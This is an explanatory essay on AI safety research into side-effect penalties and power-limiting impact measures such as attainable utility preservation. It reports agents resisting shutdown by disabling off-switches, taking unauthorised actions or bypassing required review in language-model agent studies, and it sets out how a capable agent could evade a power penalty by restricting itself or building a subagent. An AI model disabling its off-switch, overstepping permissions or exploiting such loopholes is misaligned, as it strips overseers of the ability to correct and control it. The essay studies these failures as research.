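A simpler baseline is the state of the world when the agent started. This works in a room where nothing else moves, but elsewhere it gives the agent a reason to interfere with other people. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a simulated restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. Eating the sushi can't be undone, so under some of the penalties tested, the agent took the dish off the belt before it reached the customer.

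We can avoid this by comparing the world with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing from the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent has no reason to stop him. But with this baseline, an agent may undo its own good work. In another test, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the agent is penalized while the vase stays intact. The agent can therefore collect the reward for rescuing the vase, then put it back on the belt to avoid further penalties.

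*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced a baseline that removes this incentive. It compares each of the agent's actions with doing nothing at that step. The agent receives one penalty for taking the vase off the belt and gains nothing by putting the vase back.

However, this baseline can miss delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact a moment later. Once the vase is falling, it will break whether or not the agent does anything more, so the baseline includes the broken vase. To catch such effects, the agent can predict what would happen if it dropped the vase and then did nothing, and compare that with what would happen if it didn't drop the vase.

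Even this does not prevent all side effects. Krakovna and colleagues' paper on future tasks describes an agent that has to open the front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The agent is penalized for the predicted breakage when it opens the door. But once the door is open, the vase will break if the agent does nothing more, so closing the door does not reduce the penalty, and the agent leaves it open.

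They therefore recommended going back to the baseline in which the agent does nothing from the start, which gives it a reason to close the door. That also brings back the risk that an agent will put a rescued vase back on the belt. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* discusses a remedy in which the agent keeps earning reward for as long as the task stays done. But this gives the agent a reason to avoid shutdown. This attempt to fix the side-effect penalty creates an incentive to keep power, which suggests that designers cannot always work on side effects and power-seeking separately.

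Doing nothing is also not always safe. If an AI system stops steering a car on a winding road, the car crashes. Krakovna and colleagues pointed out that an impact measure using that crash as its baseline would not penalize the system for spilling coffee on the seats. A system that runs a national power grid would have a similar problem, since the baseline might include a blackout. A designer could instead use a baseline policy that experts know to be safe, such as following the road, but someone has to write that policy for each kind of task.

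### Counting what is out of reach

The designer also has to decide how to measure the distance from the baseline. One option is to measure how hard it would be for the agent to return to the baseline state. This measure reaches its maximum after any irreversible change, so the penalty for breaking a hundred vases is the same as for breaking one. If the task requires the agent to break anything, the penalty gives it no reason to avoid further damage.

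*Relative reachability*, which Krakovna and colleagues proposed instead, looks at every state the agent might want to reach. The reachability of a state y from a state x is

R(x; y) = the expected value of γ^N

where N is the number of steps the agent needs to get from x to y by the best route, and γ is a discount rate. If γ is 0.9, a state two steps away has a reachability of 0.81, and a state that the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. For the current state s and the baseline state s′, the deviation is

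d(s; s′) = the average over all states y of max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0)

In words, it is the average amount of reachability that the agent has lost compared with the baseline. Gains in reachability do not count.

Suppose an agent in a room full of vases can break any of them but mend none. We ignore everything except which vases are intact, and set γ to 1 so that only permanent losses count. Breaking one vase rules out every state in which that vase is intact, which is half of them. Breaking a second rules out half of the rest. After breaking n vases, the agent can no longer reach 1 − 1/2ⁿ of the states, which is 50% for one vase, 75% for two and 99.9% for ten. The measure therefore treats breaking a hundred vases as barely worse than breaking ten. This matters for catastrophes because an agent that has already done great damage would have almost no reason to avoid doing more.

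Designers could add up the losses differently, but they would first have to notice the problem, and a formula that looks sensible for one vase may give strange results in a disaster.

### Random goals and a vase

Turner's method, attainable utility preservation, measures lost or gained ability to achieve goals. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner and colleagues gave the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions, which are extra goals that it never pursues. For each auxiliary goal i, let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most reward the agent could expect if it took action a in state s and then did its best to achieve that goal. Let ∅ stand for doing nothing. The agent's reward is then

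R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × [sum over i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|] / [sum over i of Qᵢ(s, ∅)]

The top of the fraction adds up how much the action changes the agent's abilities, and the bottom is the total ability it would have after doing nothing. Dividing by this total turns the penalty into a proportion, so it comes out the same whether the auxiliary rewards run up to 1 or 1,000.

The designer can choose these goals at random, without knowing what people value. This can work because an agent's abilities to achieve different goals tend to rise and fall together. If a robot wrecks a machine in a factory, it becomes worse at making every product that needs the machine. It probably also becomes worse at achieving the goal that the designer should have specified.

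For the vase example, we use one auxiliary goal and invented numbers, and treat each route as one action. The goal's value is 10 if the agent does nothing, 6 if it breaks the vase, and 9.5 if it takes a detour, because the detour uses a little time.

| Plan | Task reward | Auxiliary value | Penalty before weighting | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do nothing | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
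| Short path, breaking the vase | 1 | 6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.92 |
| Detour | 0.9 | 9.5 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

The agent breaks the vase when λ is below about 0.29, because the penalty is too small. Above that it takes the detour, until λ exceeds 18 and it does nothing. A designer who started with a harsh penalty and gradually relaxed it, as Turner suggested, would therefore see the agent take the detour before seeing it break the vase.

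This depends on the auxiliary goal involving vases. Suppose the goal concerns only how quickly the agent can reach the garden, and the goal's value is 9.8 after the agent breaks the vase. The penalty for breaking the vase is then 0.02, less than the 0.05 for the detour. No penalty weight will make the agent take the detour, since a larger weight penalizes the detour more than it penalizes breaking the vase. Using several random goals makes this failure less likely.

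The formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses. Turner and colleagues included gains because disabling an off-switch increases an agent's abilities, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it. Random-reward AUP therefore limits power to some extent, although Turner later changed the method to target only gains in the agent's ability to achieve its own goal. Krakovna and colleagues warned that penalising gains could make an agent worse at bringing about changes that people want.

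### The next job in the same room

Side effects often matter because somebody will want to do something else in the same place. The future-tasks method of Krakovna and colleagues uses this idea directly. It gives the agent a bonus for still being able to do a second job, which it does not know yet. At the end of the current task, in state s, the bonus is

bonus(s) = β × the sum over tasks i of F(i) × Vᵢ(s)

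where F(i) is the probability that task i comes next, and Vᵢ(s) is the expected value of γ^N if the agent needs N steps to do it. The weight β plays a similar role to λ. Krakovna and colleagues made every possible goal state equally likely to be the next task. If the agent has broken the vase, it can never put flowers in it, and it loses that part of the bonus.

This simple version gives the agent a reason to steal the sushi, because the next job might involve sushi. To prevent this, the full method adds an imaginary second agent that did nothing during the first task. The real agent gets the bonus for a future task only if both could do it, and the slower of the two determines its size:

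Vᵢ(s, s′) = the expected value of γ^max(N, N′)

Here N′ is the number of steps the imaginary agent needs from the baseline state s′. Suppose γ is 0.9, the real agent could put flowers in the vase in two steps, and the imaginary agent would need five. The bonus is then 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, and the real agent gets nothing extra for being faster. If the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, the agent gets no bonus for saving it.

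Krakovna and colleagues also defined interference precisely. An agent has an incentive to interfere if, with the task reward set to zero, any policy would earn more bonus than the baseline policy. They proved that their method creates no such incentive when every action has a predictable result, but left the case of chance events for later work.

In a predictable world, the method gives the same incentives as relative reachability with the same baseline. It does not penalise power. An agent that gains the ability to do many more tasks keeps its full bonus, as long as it can still do everything that would have been possible by default.

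### Tests in very small worlds

Before 2025, researchers tested these methods mainly in gridworlds, simulated worlds made of a few squares where an agent can usually move one square at a time or stay put. Turner and colleagues used five gridworlds, in which the agent should avoid pushing a crate into a corner where nobody can get it out, bumping into a person, disabling its off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt, and blocking a pallet on its way to someone.

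Random-reward AUP avoided all five kinds of misbehaviour, relative reachability avoided three, and an agent with no penalty avoided two. The agent with no penalty passed the vase and pallet tests because only a badly designed penalty gives an agent a reason to misbehave there. Relative reachability failed the off-switch and vase tests. Turner and colleagues thought these failures had more to do with its baseline and with ignoring gains in reachability than with counting states, and expected it to pass all five tests if they changed the first two.

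In the crate test, five random goals were enough to make the agent careful. This supports the idea that abilities tend to rise and fall together, at least in a world with a few dozen states. But a version of AUP without a model to predict future steps failed the off-switch test because it did not account for the delayed benefit of disabling the switch.

Krakovna and colleagues later tested the future-tasks method in a puzzle where an agent collects coins and can get boxes permanently stuck by pushing them. With two boxes, an agent without the bonus caused an average of 2 side effects per game, and the exact method reduced that to 0. With three boxes, the exact method ran out of memory, but an approximate version that used a neural network to estimate the bonus reduced the average from 3 to 1.04.

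Calculating relative reachability exactly has the same difficulty, since it requires comparing every state with every other. If a tiny puzzle with three boxes is too large for an exact calculation, a measure for the real world will have to be approximate. A superintelligent system could estimate far more than a small neural network can, but designers would need a way to check its estimates, especially if wrong estimates improved its score.

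### SafeLife

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested AUP in SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. The agent earned reward for tasks such as creating grey cells or removing red ones, but its reward function ignored the green patterns, which are easy to destroy. The researchers measured side effects by comparing the green cells at the end of each game with where they would have been if the agent had not disturbed them.

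Nobody told the agent that green cells mattered. It first moved at random for 100,000 steps while a neural network learned to compress the agent's observations into a single number, which became the only auxiliary reward. The agent spent another million steps learning how well it could earn this reward, then trained on its real task with a penalty for changing that ability.

The researchers compared AUP with an agent that used the same learning algorithm without a penalty. In four kinds of game, AUP caused about 28%, 75%, 63% and 39% as many side effects as that agent did. It earned less reward in the third game and about as much or more in the others. In the fourth, where new cells also appeared at random, it earned 11% more. Turner and colleagues suspected that the penalty somehow helped the agent learn.

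This is impressive for a goal with no intended meaning. But a much cruder penalty, which counted every cell that differed from the start of the game, prevented more side effects in two of the four games, though it earned less reward. In those two games, no cells appear at random, so the agent causes most changes. In the game where cells did appear at random, the agent with the crude penalty moved erratically and usually earned nothing. AUP's advantage is therefore clearest in environments that change on their own, and a real system would have to work in one.

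In one set of games, larger penalties reduced both side effects and reward. Without a penalty, the agent earned a reward of 31.4 and had a side-effect score of 4.25. With the penalty's weight, λ, at 0.1, AUP earned 30.9 and scored 2.19, so it avoided about half of the side effects with little loss of reward. With λ at 0.5, its reward fell to 12.1 and its side-effect score to 0.99. With λ at 5, the agent stopped moving, and both numbers were zero.

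Halving the damage would be very good for a cleaning robot but not nearly enough for a system whose side effects could kill billions of people. The researchers had to give up most of the useful work to get the damage close to zero in this experiment.

It is also unclear why the method worked as well as it did. In the small gridworlds, more auxiliary goals had meant fewer side effects, but in SafeLife, four goals reduced the agent's reward to 9.6 and eight reduced it to 0.2, which surprised the researchers. In the main comparison, they also tested the agents on the same games used for training. Since the penalty only shapes what an agent eventually learns, the agent can still do serious damage during training.

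### Pigeons, cats and hurricanes

A designer could penalize some disasters without knowing much about human values. In Krakovna's example of the escaped virus, a pandemic would make a vast number of states unreachable, including every state in which its victims are alive. If the penalty for a pandemic outweighs the value of 200 virus designs, the system has a reason to give up two designs for a safety check that removes a 1% risk of a pandemic. It also has a reason to look for faults it does not yet know about. This is the best argument for an impact measure, since a limit on power alone gives the system neither reason.

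Attainable utility preservation (AUP) measures what the agent itself can achieve. If a superintelligent system no longer depended on people and its auxiliary goals all concerned machinery, a pandemic might barely change its abilities, so AUP might barely penalize the system for causing one. A measure that covered every possible state would not have this gap, but nobody can compute one for the real world.

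How bad a smaller harm is depends much more on what people care about. Suppose a delivery robot's brakes fail and it has to hit either two cats or three pigeons. If we count dead animals as we counted broken vases, two deaths rule out 75% of the possible states and three rule out 87.5%, so the robot hits the cats. Most people would probably rather it hit the pigeons. Krakovna and colleagues suggested giving more weight to states that people value, and learning these weights from human feedback. This would help, but it requires some of the knowledge about human values that the impact measure was meant to make unnecessary.

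Not every side effect is bad. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* gives the example of an agent whose ordinary movements change the weather, because small disturbances in the atmosphere can grow into large ones. Shifting rain by a day is usually harmless, but causing a hurricane is not. If the impact measure treats both simply as large changes, a high penalty weight stops the agent from moving at all, and a low one might not prevent the hurricane.

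A more intelligent agent could make this problem worse because it would predict more of the distant consequences of its actions. Making it a poorer forecaster would also make it worse at avoiding damage. Describing the world in less detail might hide some harmless differences, but changes in the weather would still show up. Intelligence helps an agent estimate its impact, but a superintelligent system would also need a better definition of which impacts matter.

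### Side effects of language-model agents

Language-model agents have made side effects a practical problem. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and tickets. In 15.2% of runs, the agent took an unauthorised action, such as changing the wrong item or contacting the wrong person. The rate was still 12.8% among runs that achieved the user's goal, so a developer who checked only for task completion would miss most of these actions.

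Ambiguous requests led to unauthorised actions in 38.8% of runs, compared with an average of 8.4% for the other kinds of task. An impact penalty could give an agent a reason to ask before it cancels a meeting, but it cannot help the agent work out which meeting the user meant.

Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein tested a penalty on side effects more directly in *The Helpful Agent Problem* (October 2026). In their test, two agents work on separate tasks in a shared collection of software. One needs a change to a file that the other owns. The rules require the change to go through a reviewer, who is unavailable. The owner can still make the change itself, although it earns nothing for helping. The researchers call this a *favour*, and count it as harmful if it breaks the software of another team that has no agent present.

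In every task in the penalty experiment, the obvious way to do a favour causes harm, but a safe alternative would work equally well. In one example, an agent wants to fetch up to 1,000 records at a time, but a shared setting limits everyone to 100. The owner can raise the limit for everyone, which breaks another team's software, or add a separate setting for that agent.

Choudhury and colleagues gave 20 series of ten such tasks to the model GPT-6-Luna. The agents normally earned 10 points for every test their own work passed. In the penalty version, they also lost 10 points for every test that failed in the absent team's software. With the penalty, the share of favours that caused harm fell from 43.9% to 24.1%, and the share of tasks in which the owner did a favour fell from 77.5% to 70.5%.

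With the penalty, the number of harmful favours in 200 tasks fell from about 68 to 34, and the number of harmless ones rose from about 87 to 107. The agents often found a safer way to help rather than simply becoming less helpful, though in some cases the penalty discouraged harmless favours. One owner had previously extended how long a single service kept its logs, which harmed no one, but with the penalty it endorsed the same change and left it to the absent reviewer.

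The penalty itself may not have made the difference, because the agents also learned how many of the absent team's tests had failed. When Choudhury and colleagues gave agents reports of these failures without any penalty, the share of favours that caused harm fell to 25.5%, or to 20.7% if the reports identified the exact change responsible. The agents also did more favours than before. This suggests that much of the original damage came from ignorance. Such reports would not be enough to stop a system that already foresees the damage and causes it anyway.

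The penalty was also much easier to design than a general impact measure. It counted failures in tests written for the absent team, so it covered only damage people had anticipated. The researchers described the penalty in the agents' instructions but did not train the agents with it. The experiment therefore shows that a model can respond to a stated penalty, but not that training would make it avoid side effects in general.

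Other changes worked at least as well. In a small comparison with a mix of harmful and harmless tasks, keeping the reviewer available eliminated unreviewed favours, and the agents that needed help completed 93% of their tasks. The choice of model also mattered in the main experiment, which had no penalty. At most 1.4% of Claude Sonnet 5.5's risky favours caused harm, compared with 25% to 75% for the other three models.

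Another approach is to label irreversible actions in advance. In *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) labelled each software tool according to whether it only calculates something, reads data, makes a change that people can correct, or does something they cannot take back, such as sending an email. They then trained small language models to ask the user for confirmation before any irreversible action.

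The models learned this for the tools they were trained on, but it carried over only partly to new ones. They seemed to associate it with the names of particular tools, and adding the labels to the tools' descriptions helped only a little. Training that specifically discouraged bad actions worked no better than further training on good examples. Larger models may generalise better, but a superintelligent system might invent actions that nobody had thought to label.

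## Can an agent be penalised for gaining power and still be useful?

A penalty on power avoids some of the problems impact measures have with distant effects. An agent that considers only its own abilities does not have to predict which of its movements will cause a hurricane, or decide whether rearranging unreachable stars counts as a large change. Turner's ideal agent, if its job were to make paperclips, might make production a little more efficient, but it would not build lots of factories or copy itself.

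Near the end of his 2020 series, Turner looked for a formula that would produce this behaviour in a superintelligent agent. He started with the one he had used in small simulations and changed it four times. For simplicity, he assumed the agent could observe everything and instantly work out the best policy.

### Survival as a measure of power

In the starting formula, the agent receives its task reward minus

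λ × |Q_aux(s, a) − Q_aux(s, ∅)| / Q_aux(s, ∅)

Q_aux(s, a) again measures how well the agent could achieve an auxiliary goal after action a, and ∅ means doing nothing for one step. Turner now considered a single auxiliary goal, survival, instead of random ones. It gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent is switched on and 0 whenever it is off.

Survival is a good stand-in for power, because most things that make an agent more powerful also help it stay switched on. The penalty would apply to hoarding resources, avoiding an immediate shutdown and taking over the world. Turner thought that if the agent also compared its abilities a week later, the formula would cover all the classic stories of AI catastrophe.

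But a very intelligent agent might gain power without raising this number. Turner imagined a machine that monitors the agent and holds it to its original chance of surviving whenever the agent tries to maximise its survival. The agent's measured ability to survive would stay the same while its ability to do everything else grew.

Agents usually want power for the sake of their own goals, so Turner replaced survival with the agent's own task reward, R:

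λ × |Q_R(s, a) − Q_R(s, ∅)| / Q_R(s, ∅)

Agent-reward AUP is based on this idea. The trick with the machine no longer works, because an agent cannot get better at achieving its goal while its ability to achieve that goal stays fixed.

One complication is that the agent now maximises its task reward minus a penalty, so the relevant power is its ability to earn this lower total. Turner replied that a penalty can only reduce the total, so the agent's ability to earn task reward limits its ability to earn penalised reward. He noted that the agent could still move closer to that limit. For example, if it can earn 9 units of task reward but only 5 after penalties, it might raise the 5 towards 9 without any recorded gain in power.

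### Separating reward from power

The new formula penalised the agent for doing its job. Q_R includes the reward for the action itself, so an agent that earned a reward for painting a car pink would also pay a penalty for earning it. Turner therefore left out the immediate reward and compared only V_R, the most the agent could expect to earn from the next state onwards:

λ × |V_R(after a) − V_R(after ∅)| / Q_R(s, ∅)

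Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, pointed out that this is safe only if the agent can safely maximise its reward in a single step.

Turner then changed the denominator. Suppose the designers will switch the agent off in five minutes, and it can prevent this by disabling the switch. Its best attainable value is 10 if it acts now and 9.99 if it waits a moment and disables the switch then. The difference is only 0.01, so the formula above gives a penalty of about 0.001λ for escaping shutdown. To fix this, Turner divided by the amount the agent loses by pausing for one step:

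λ × |V_R(after a) − V_R(after ∅)| / [V_R(s) − Q_R(s, ∅)]

The loss from pausing is also 0.01, so the penalty for disabling the switch is now λ. If the agent loses nothing by pausing, the denominator is zero and the agent does nothing.

Turner had another reason for rescaling. He thought an agent could go from 50% to 90% of the best attainable value just by being more useful to its designers and taking basic security precautions, but that going from 90% to 99% would probably mean taking power away from people. The last gains should therefore be penalised most. The new denominator does not achieve this, because it is the same for every action available at a given moment and so scales all the penalties by the same factor.

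His last change was to penalise only increases:

λ × max(V_R(after a) − V_R(after ∅), 0) / [V_R(s) − Q_R(s, ∅)]

An agent often lowers its attainable value when it uses up a one-time opportunity or chooses a cautious plan over the best one. Turner did not want to discourage either, so he removed the penalty for lowering attainable value. But this also removed any penalty for damage that leaves the agent less able to earn reward, as in Krakovna's example of the escaped virus.

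### A takeover in numbers

Suppose an agent can attain a value of at most 10 now, 9 after a pause, 9.05 after a modest plan and 9.9 after a takeover. We ignore discounting, treat each plan as one action, and assume the agent earns nothing during the pause. The denominator is 10 − 9 = 1, so the penalty is 0.05λ for the modest plan and 0.9λ for the takeover.

We also need to know how much task reward each plan earns, which can be much less than the agent could attain. Suppose the modest plan earns 6 in total, the takeover earns 10, and never acting earns nothing.

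| Plan | Task reward | Penalty | Score at λ = 200 | Score at λ = 50 | Score at λ = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Modest plan | 6 | 0.05λ | −4 | 3.5 | 5.9 |
| Takeover | 10 | 0.9λ | −170 | −35 | 8.2 |

The agent does nothing when λ is above 120, takes over when λ is below about 4.7, and chooses the modest plan in between. Designers who started with a large λ and lowered it slowly, as Turner suggested, would therefore see the modest plan first.

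The takeover's penalty is 18 times the modest plan's, and Turner thought a ratio of about ten would guarantee that this procedure avoids catastrophe. His condition is attractive because designers would need only a rough idea of how much more power a catastrophe requires, rather than a list of every plan the agent might think of.

The penalties alone are not quite enough, though. If the modest plan earned 0.5 instead of 6, the agent would take over as soon as λ fell below about 11.1, and would never choose the modest plan. The agent will choose the modest plan first only if that plan earns more reward per unit of penalty than the takeover. If its penalty is a tenth as large, it must earn more than a tenth as much reward. Turner's proofs account for this, and he thought there would usually be reasonable plans that earned at least 20% of the maximum. He was less sure what would happen if they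 earned very little.

The useful range also shrinks if the task requires the agent to learn. Suppose the modest plan includes reading some textbooks that raise the agent's attainable value to 9.5, so that the plan's penalty is 0.5λ. The agent now chooses this plan only when λ is between 10 and 12. Designers who halved λ at each step could go from 16, where the agent does nothing, to 8, where it takes over. Turner recognised that the size of the steps matters, and suggested starting with an allowance no bigger than the impact of making one paperclip, then increasing it by the same amount each time. But designers who make the steps too large may find out only when the agent takes over.

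The penalty's denominator creates another difficulty. If some other action would raise the best attainable value from 10 to 19, while the value after a pause stayed at 9, the denominator would be 10 and the penalty for the takeover would fall to 0.09λ. A reader worried that an agent would deliberately create such moments and gain power during them. Turner replied that limiting the reward per step might prevent this, and that researchers could test for it.

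### The off-switch test

Turner reported one test of the final formula, in a gridworld with only about 19 states. The agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal, which takes more than two turns. The designers will switch it off after two turns unless it disables the off-switch.

He wrote that the final version "only resists correction" when λ, the penalty weight, is at most 0.125. This means the agent disables the switch at those weights and leaves it alone at higher ones. An early version of random-reward AUP, which looked only one step ahead, disabled the switch at any λ up to 1, so the final version needs only about an eighth of the penalty weight to prevent this.

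This is an improvement, and the reason for the penalty is better too. The early version penalised the agent for reaching the goal, because that ended the game and left the agent unable to achieve any auxiliary goal. When λ was above 1, finishing the task was no longer worth the penalty, so the agent had no reason to disable the switch. The final version penalises the agent's steps towards the goal but does not penalise reaching it.

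But the test cannot show that the agent is useful, because the agent can reach the goal only by disabling the switch. If it lets the designers switch it off instead, we learn that it can leave the switch alone, but not whether it could do a task that has a safe solution.

It is also unclear whether disabling the switch should always count as misbehaviour. When Turner first introduced AUP in 2018, Krakovna pointed out that a switch in a gridworld could represent a supervisor's decision, which the agent should respect, or an obstacle, which it should remove. A penalty on gains in ability treats both cases the same, but to tell them apart the agent needs to know who put the switch there and why.

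### Preparing to do a job

Shah liked the aim of keeping an AI system's power low and thought it would probably work if somebody could do it. He objected to Turner's more specific idea, that an agent should pursue a goal without becoming more able to pursue it. Pursuing a goal over time means acting now to make success more likely later, and that makes the agent more able to achieve the goal. The only exception is an action that earns its reward immediately, and an agent limited to such actions would be too short-sighted to be useful.

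Turner answered with his example of the factory manager, who can still plan ahead and prevent problems without increasing production capacity. He also distinguished between three plans:

- making 10 paperclips a day
- making 10 a day while also taking over the planet and controlling factories that could make millions, but never do
- taking over the planet and making millions a day

The first two produce the same number of paperclips, but we can easily see that the second involves far more power.

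Shah thought the example made sense only because Turner had named specific things the manager must not do, such as upgrading the machines. He asked whether the manager could buy a new factory, or spread propaganda that persuaded other people to hand over their paperclips. He also asked what it would mean to work on curing cancer without becoming more able to cure it. This case is harder than the factory because nearly all the work consists of learning things that make a cure more likely, so a researcher can't work within fixed abilities the way a doctor who already knows how to treat a patient can.

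Turner's three plans show that the concept is meaningful, but not where to draw the line in ordinary cases, which a formula has to specify. The final version draws it in a strange place, as another reader pointed out with the example of a paperclip machine that has to move its arm towards the wire before it can make anything. Moving the arm earns no reward but brings the machine closer to earning one, so it counts as a gain in power.

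Designers could also reward the arm movement, but they would then have to anticipate every useful step. The reader doubted that a system trained this way could do anything cleverer than its designers would have done. It might never build a new kind of paperclip machine, because nobody would have known to reward the intermediate steps.

Turner agreed that the formula penalises the agent for moving towards its objective, and called this weird. He had meant to let the agent use the resources it already has while discouraging it from gaining more. He compared this to letting an explorer who is 1,050 feet above sea level walk anywhere between 1,000 and 1,400 feet, but not climb a mountain. He admitted that his equations do not fully capture this intention, and he was pessimistic about finding a simple equation that does.

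### What the formula really penalises

Shah also worked out the penalty mathematically. He considered a predictable world in which rewards depend only on the state, and in which some action is always better than pausing. If the agent takes the best available action, then

V_R(s) − Q_R(s, ∅) = γ × [V_R(after a) − V_R(after ∅)]

The denominator of the penalty is therefore the discount rate, γ, times the numerator, so the penalty is λ/γ. Every step of the best plan incurs a penalty of at least λ, whether the plan is catastrophic or harmless.

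Shah's total for these penalties over an endless plan was infinite because he discounted the rewards but not the penalties. If we discount both, the total is finite. His main point still holds, because the penalty does not depend on how much power the plan involves. If no step can earn more than 1 and λ is greater than 1, the best plan always scores worse than doing nothing.

This might explain the result of the off-switch test. If each step adds a penalty of about 0.125 and the agent gives up when the total reaches 1, it must take about eight penalised steps. Turner did not report the number of steps, but if this is right, moving the goal further away would lower the threshold even though the switch was the same. The result would then depend as much on the distance to the goal as on the agent's reluctance to interfere with the switch.

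Shah then tried replacing Turner's denominator with a constant and assumed that doing nothing leaves the world unchanged. The formula then penalises the agent in proportion to how much reward it could get from its current state, so an agent holding wire is penalised more than one without it. Shah thought this was closer to *satisficing*, or settling for a result that is good enough, than to measuring power.

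An agent that settles for less reward might still be safer than one that maximises it. But Turner wanted to let an agent pursue its goal effectively as long as it did not gain power, and these calculations suggest that his formula often penalises effectiveness.

### Power compared with what?

We say that a burglar gains power when he finds the key to a house he couldn't enter before. But if he always knew where the key was and that nobody would stop him from taking it, picking it up doesn't change what he can ultimately do, because he could always have entered the house.

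Shah argued that a perfectly informed agent is always in this position. In our numerical example, the agent's best attainable value was 10 before the takeover. The takeover earns 0.1 immediately and leaves 9.9 to come, for the same total of 10. By its own estimate, the agent has not gained power, because it already knew it could take over. The formula records a gain only because it compares the takeover with pausing.

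Turner agreed that this also applies on average when outcomes depend on chance. A gamble may turn out better than an agent expected, but the agent can't expect that in advance. He said the argument made him more pessimistic about finding a clean definition of "don't gain power". He suspected that people use a rough rule of thumb when they say somebody has become more powerful, and that they have often only just realised what that person could already do.

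Shah saw two ways around the problem. Designers could measure the agent's ability to achieve other goals, which does change as it pursues its own. But an intelligent agent might find ways to keep this measure low while gaining power. Designers could instead compare the agent's beliefs with those of a less informed agent that had not foreseen the takeover. The takeover would then count as a gain in power, but this method would waste some of the agent's understanding of the world. Shah later suggested looking at settings with several agents, where no agent is large enough to predict everything perfectly.

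### All or nothing

Krakovna's concern that the agent would either do nothing or ignore the penalty has a simple mathematical basis. Suppose the penalty rises in proportion to the reward, so that a plan earning r has a penalty of λcr for some constant c. Its score is

r − λcr = r(1 − λc)

If λ is below 1/c, the agent chooses the plan with the most reward, which is the takeover. If λ is above 1/c, it does nothing. No weight makes it choose a plan in between.

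Our example avoided this because the modest plan earned 60% as much reward as the takeover but incurred less than 6% of the penalty. Whether Krakovna is right therefore depends on the rewards and penalties of real plans. Turner had good reason to think that some would resemble the modest plan, since putting a strawberry on a plate needs little power, far less than a takeover. Krakovna's objection is much stronger for tasks such as research, in which an agent has to become more capable to succeed.

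Researchers worried about usefulness from the start. When Turner introduced AUP in 2018, under the username TurnTrout, one commenter noted that a constant penalty of 1.01 for acting would meet nearly all of Turner's requirements for a good impact measure. No plan in his model could score more than 1, so the agent would never do anything. The commenter thought it would be hard to find a measure that needs no information about human values, prevents every catastrophic plan, and still lets the agent do useful work.

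Krakovna also questioned basing the penalty on the agent's own goal, because random goals probably cover many of the things people care about, while the agent's goal usually does not. If it did, no penalty would be needed. Turner replied that he wanted only to remove the agent's reason for taking power from people.

Shah pointed out that this reply assumes the agent's ability to achieve its own goal and people's ability to achieve theirs both depend on how much power the agent has. Otherwise, limiting the agent's ability would not protect people's. He doubted that the penalty would keep the agent's power low enough without being so strong that the agent did nothing. Turner's conjecture about catastrophe does not settle this, because it concerns what would happen if designers removed the incentive to gain power, not whether this formula removes it.

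### When an agent limits itself

Stuart Armstrong, who had helped to design the impact measure based on an AI that never switches on, found a more basic flaw. V_R is the most an agent could earn by choosing its later actions well, so it depends on which actions will be available. The formula treats these as fixed, but a capable agent can change them. If it restricts its own future actions so that acting and pausing lead to the same attainable value, then

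V_R(after a) − V_R(after ∅) = 0

and the penalty is zero, however large λ is.

This would be harmless if the agent had really become powerless. But it might first have started something that continues to pursue its goal, such as another AI system, which Armstrong calls a *subagent*. When Odysseus had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could not steer towards the Sirens, his ship still went where he had wanted it to go. Similarly, a measure of power that counts only what the agent can do itself would leave out what its subagent can do.

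Turner had expected the agent's goal to close this loophole, because an agent that cancelled the penalty would also destroy its ability to achieve the goal. One commenter replied that only the original agent has to become unable to affect the outcome. The subagent can still earn as much reward as possible, which satisfies the original agent's goal.

A reader asked how the agent could build a subagent if designers began with a high penalty for gaining power. Armstrong answered that a superintelligent agent always has the ability to build one, and that the penalty is supposed to stop it from turning that ability into actual power. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* collects his examples, which are meant to show that the agent can gain this power without triggering the penalty. In one example, a rock replaces the subagent, so banning subagents would not solve the problem.

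The flaw is especially dangerous for Turner's plan to start with a large λ and lower it slowly. That plan assumes a catastrophic action will always have a larger penalty than a reasonable one. If the agent finds a takeover with no penalty, the takeover scores 10 in our example at every λ. When λ is 200, all the honest plans score below zero, so the agent would choose the takeover. The catastrophe would then happen at the first setting, which the designers had thought was the safest.

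Random-reward AUP also has this problem. Turner told Krakovna that an agent could use a "delusion box" to hold its ability to achieve the auxiliary goals constant, and then gain power without any penalty. Armstrong found ways around the original method's penalty for gaining ability but, to his surprise, not around its penalty for losing ability. Turner's final formula drops the penalty for losing ability.

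### Can anyone repair it?

Turner largely agreed with Armstrong and wondered whether some other design would give an agent no reason to restrict itself. He thought it plausible that the problem arises because the standard mathematics treats an agent as separate from its environment, and therefore unable to change how it will make decisions later.

He had hoped that a random action would work as well as doing nothing as the baseline. A reader considered using a random baseline to defeat the subagent, since the agent would find it hard to prepare for an action it could not predict. But the reader concluded that this probably would not help, because an agent with many possible actions can arrange for nearly all of them to have the same result.

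Turner was still fairly optimistic in 2020 because he had repeatedly fixed problems that people said doomed AUP, and he expected to fix this one as well. Armstrong replied that he had repeatedly found ways to break impact measures that people said worked. Krakovna also suspected that a formula with so many corrections had more undiscovered faults.

Armstrong's side of this argument is stronger for superintelligent systems. An agent that searches for high-scoring plans will also find any fault in the formula that raises its score. Designers have to fix every serious fault, because the agent needs only one. Turner himself said the final formula was not safe enough to put in an artificial general intelligence, though he thought it had some chance of working.

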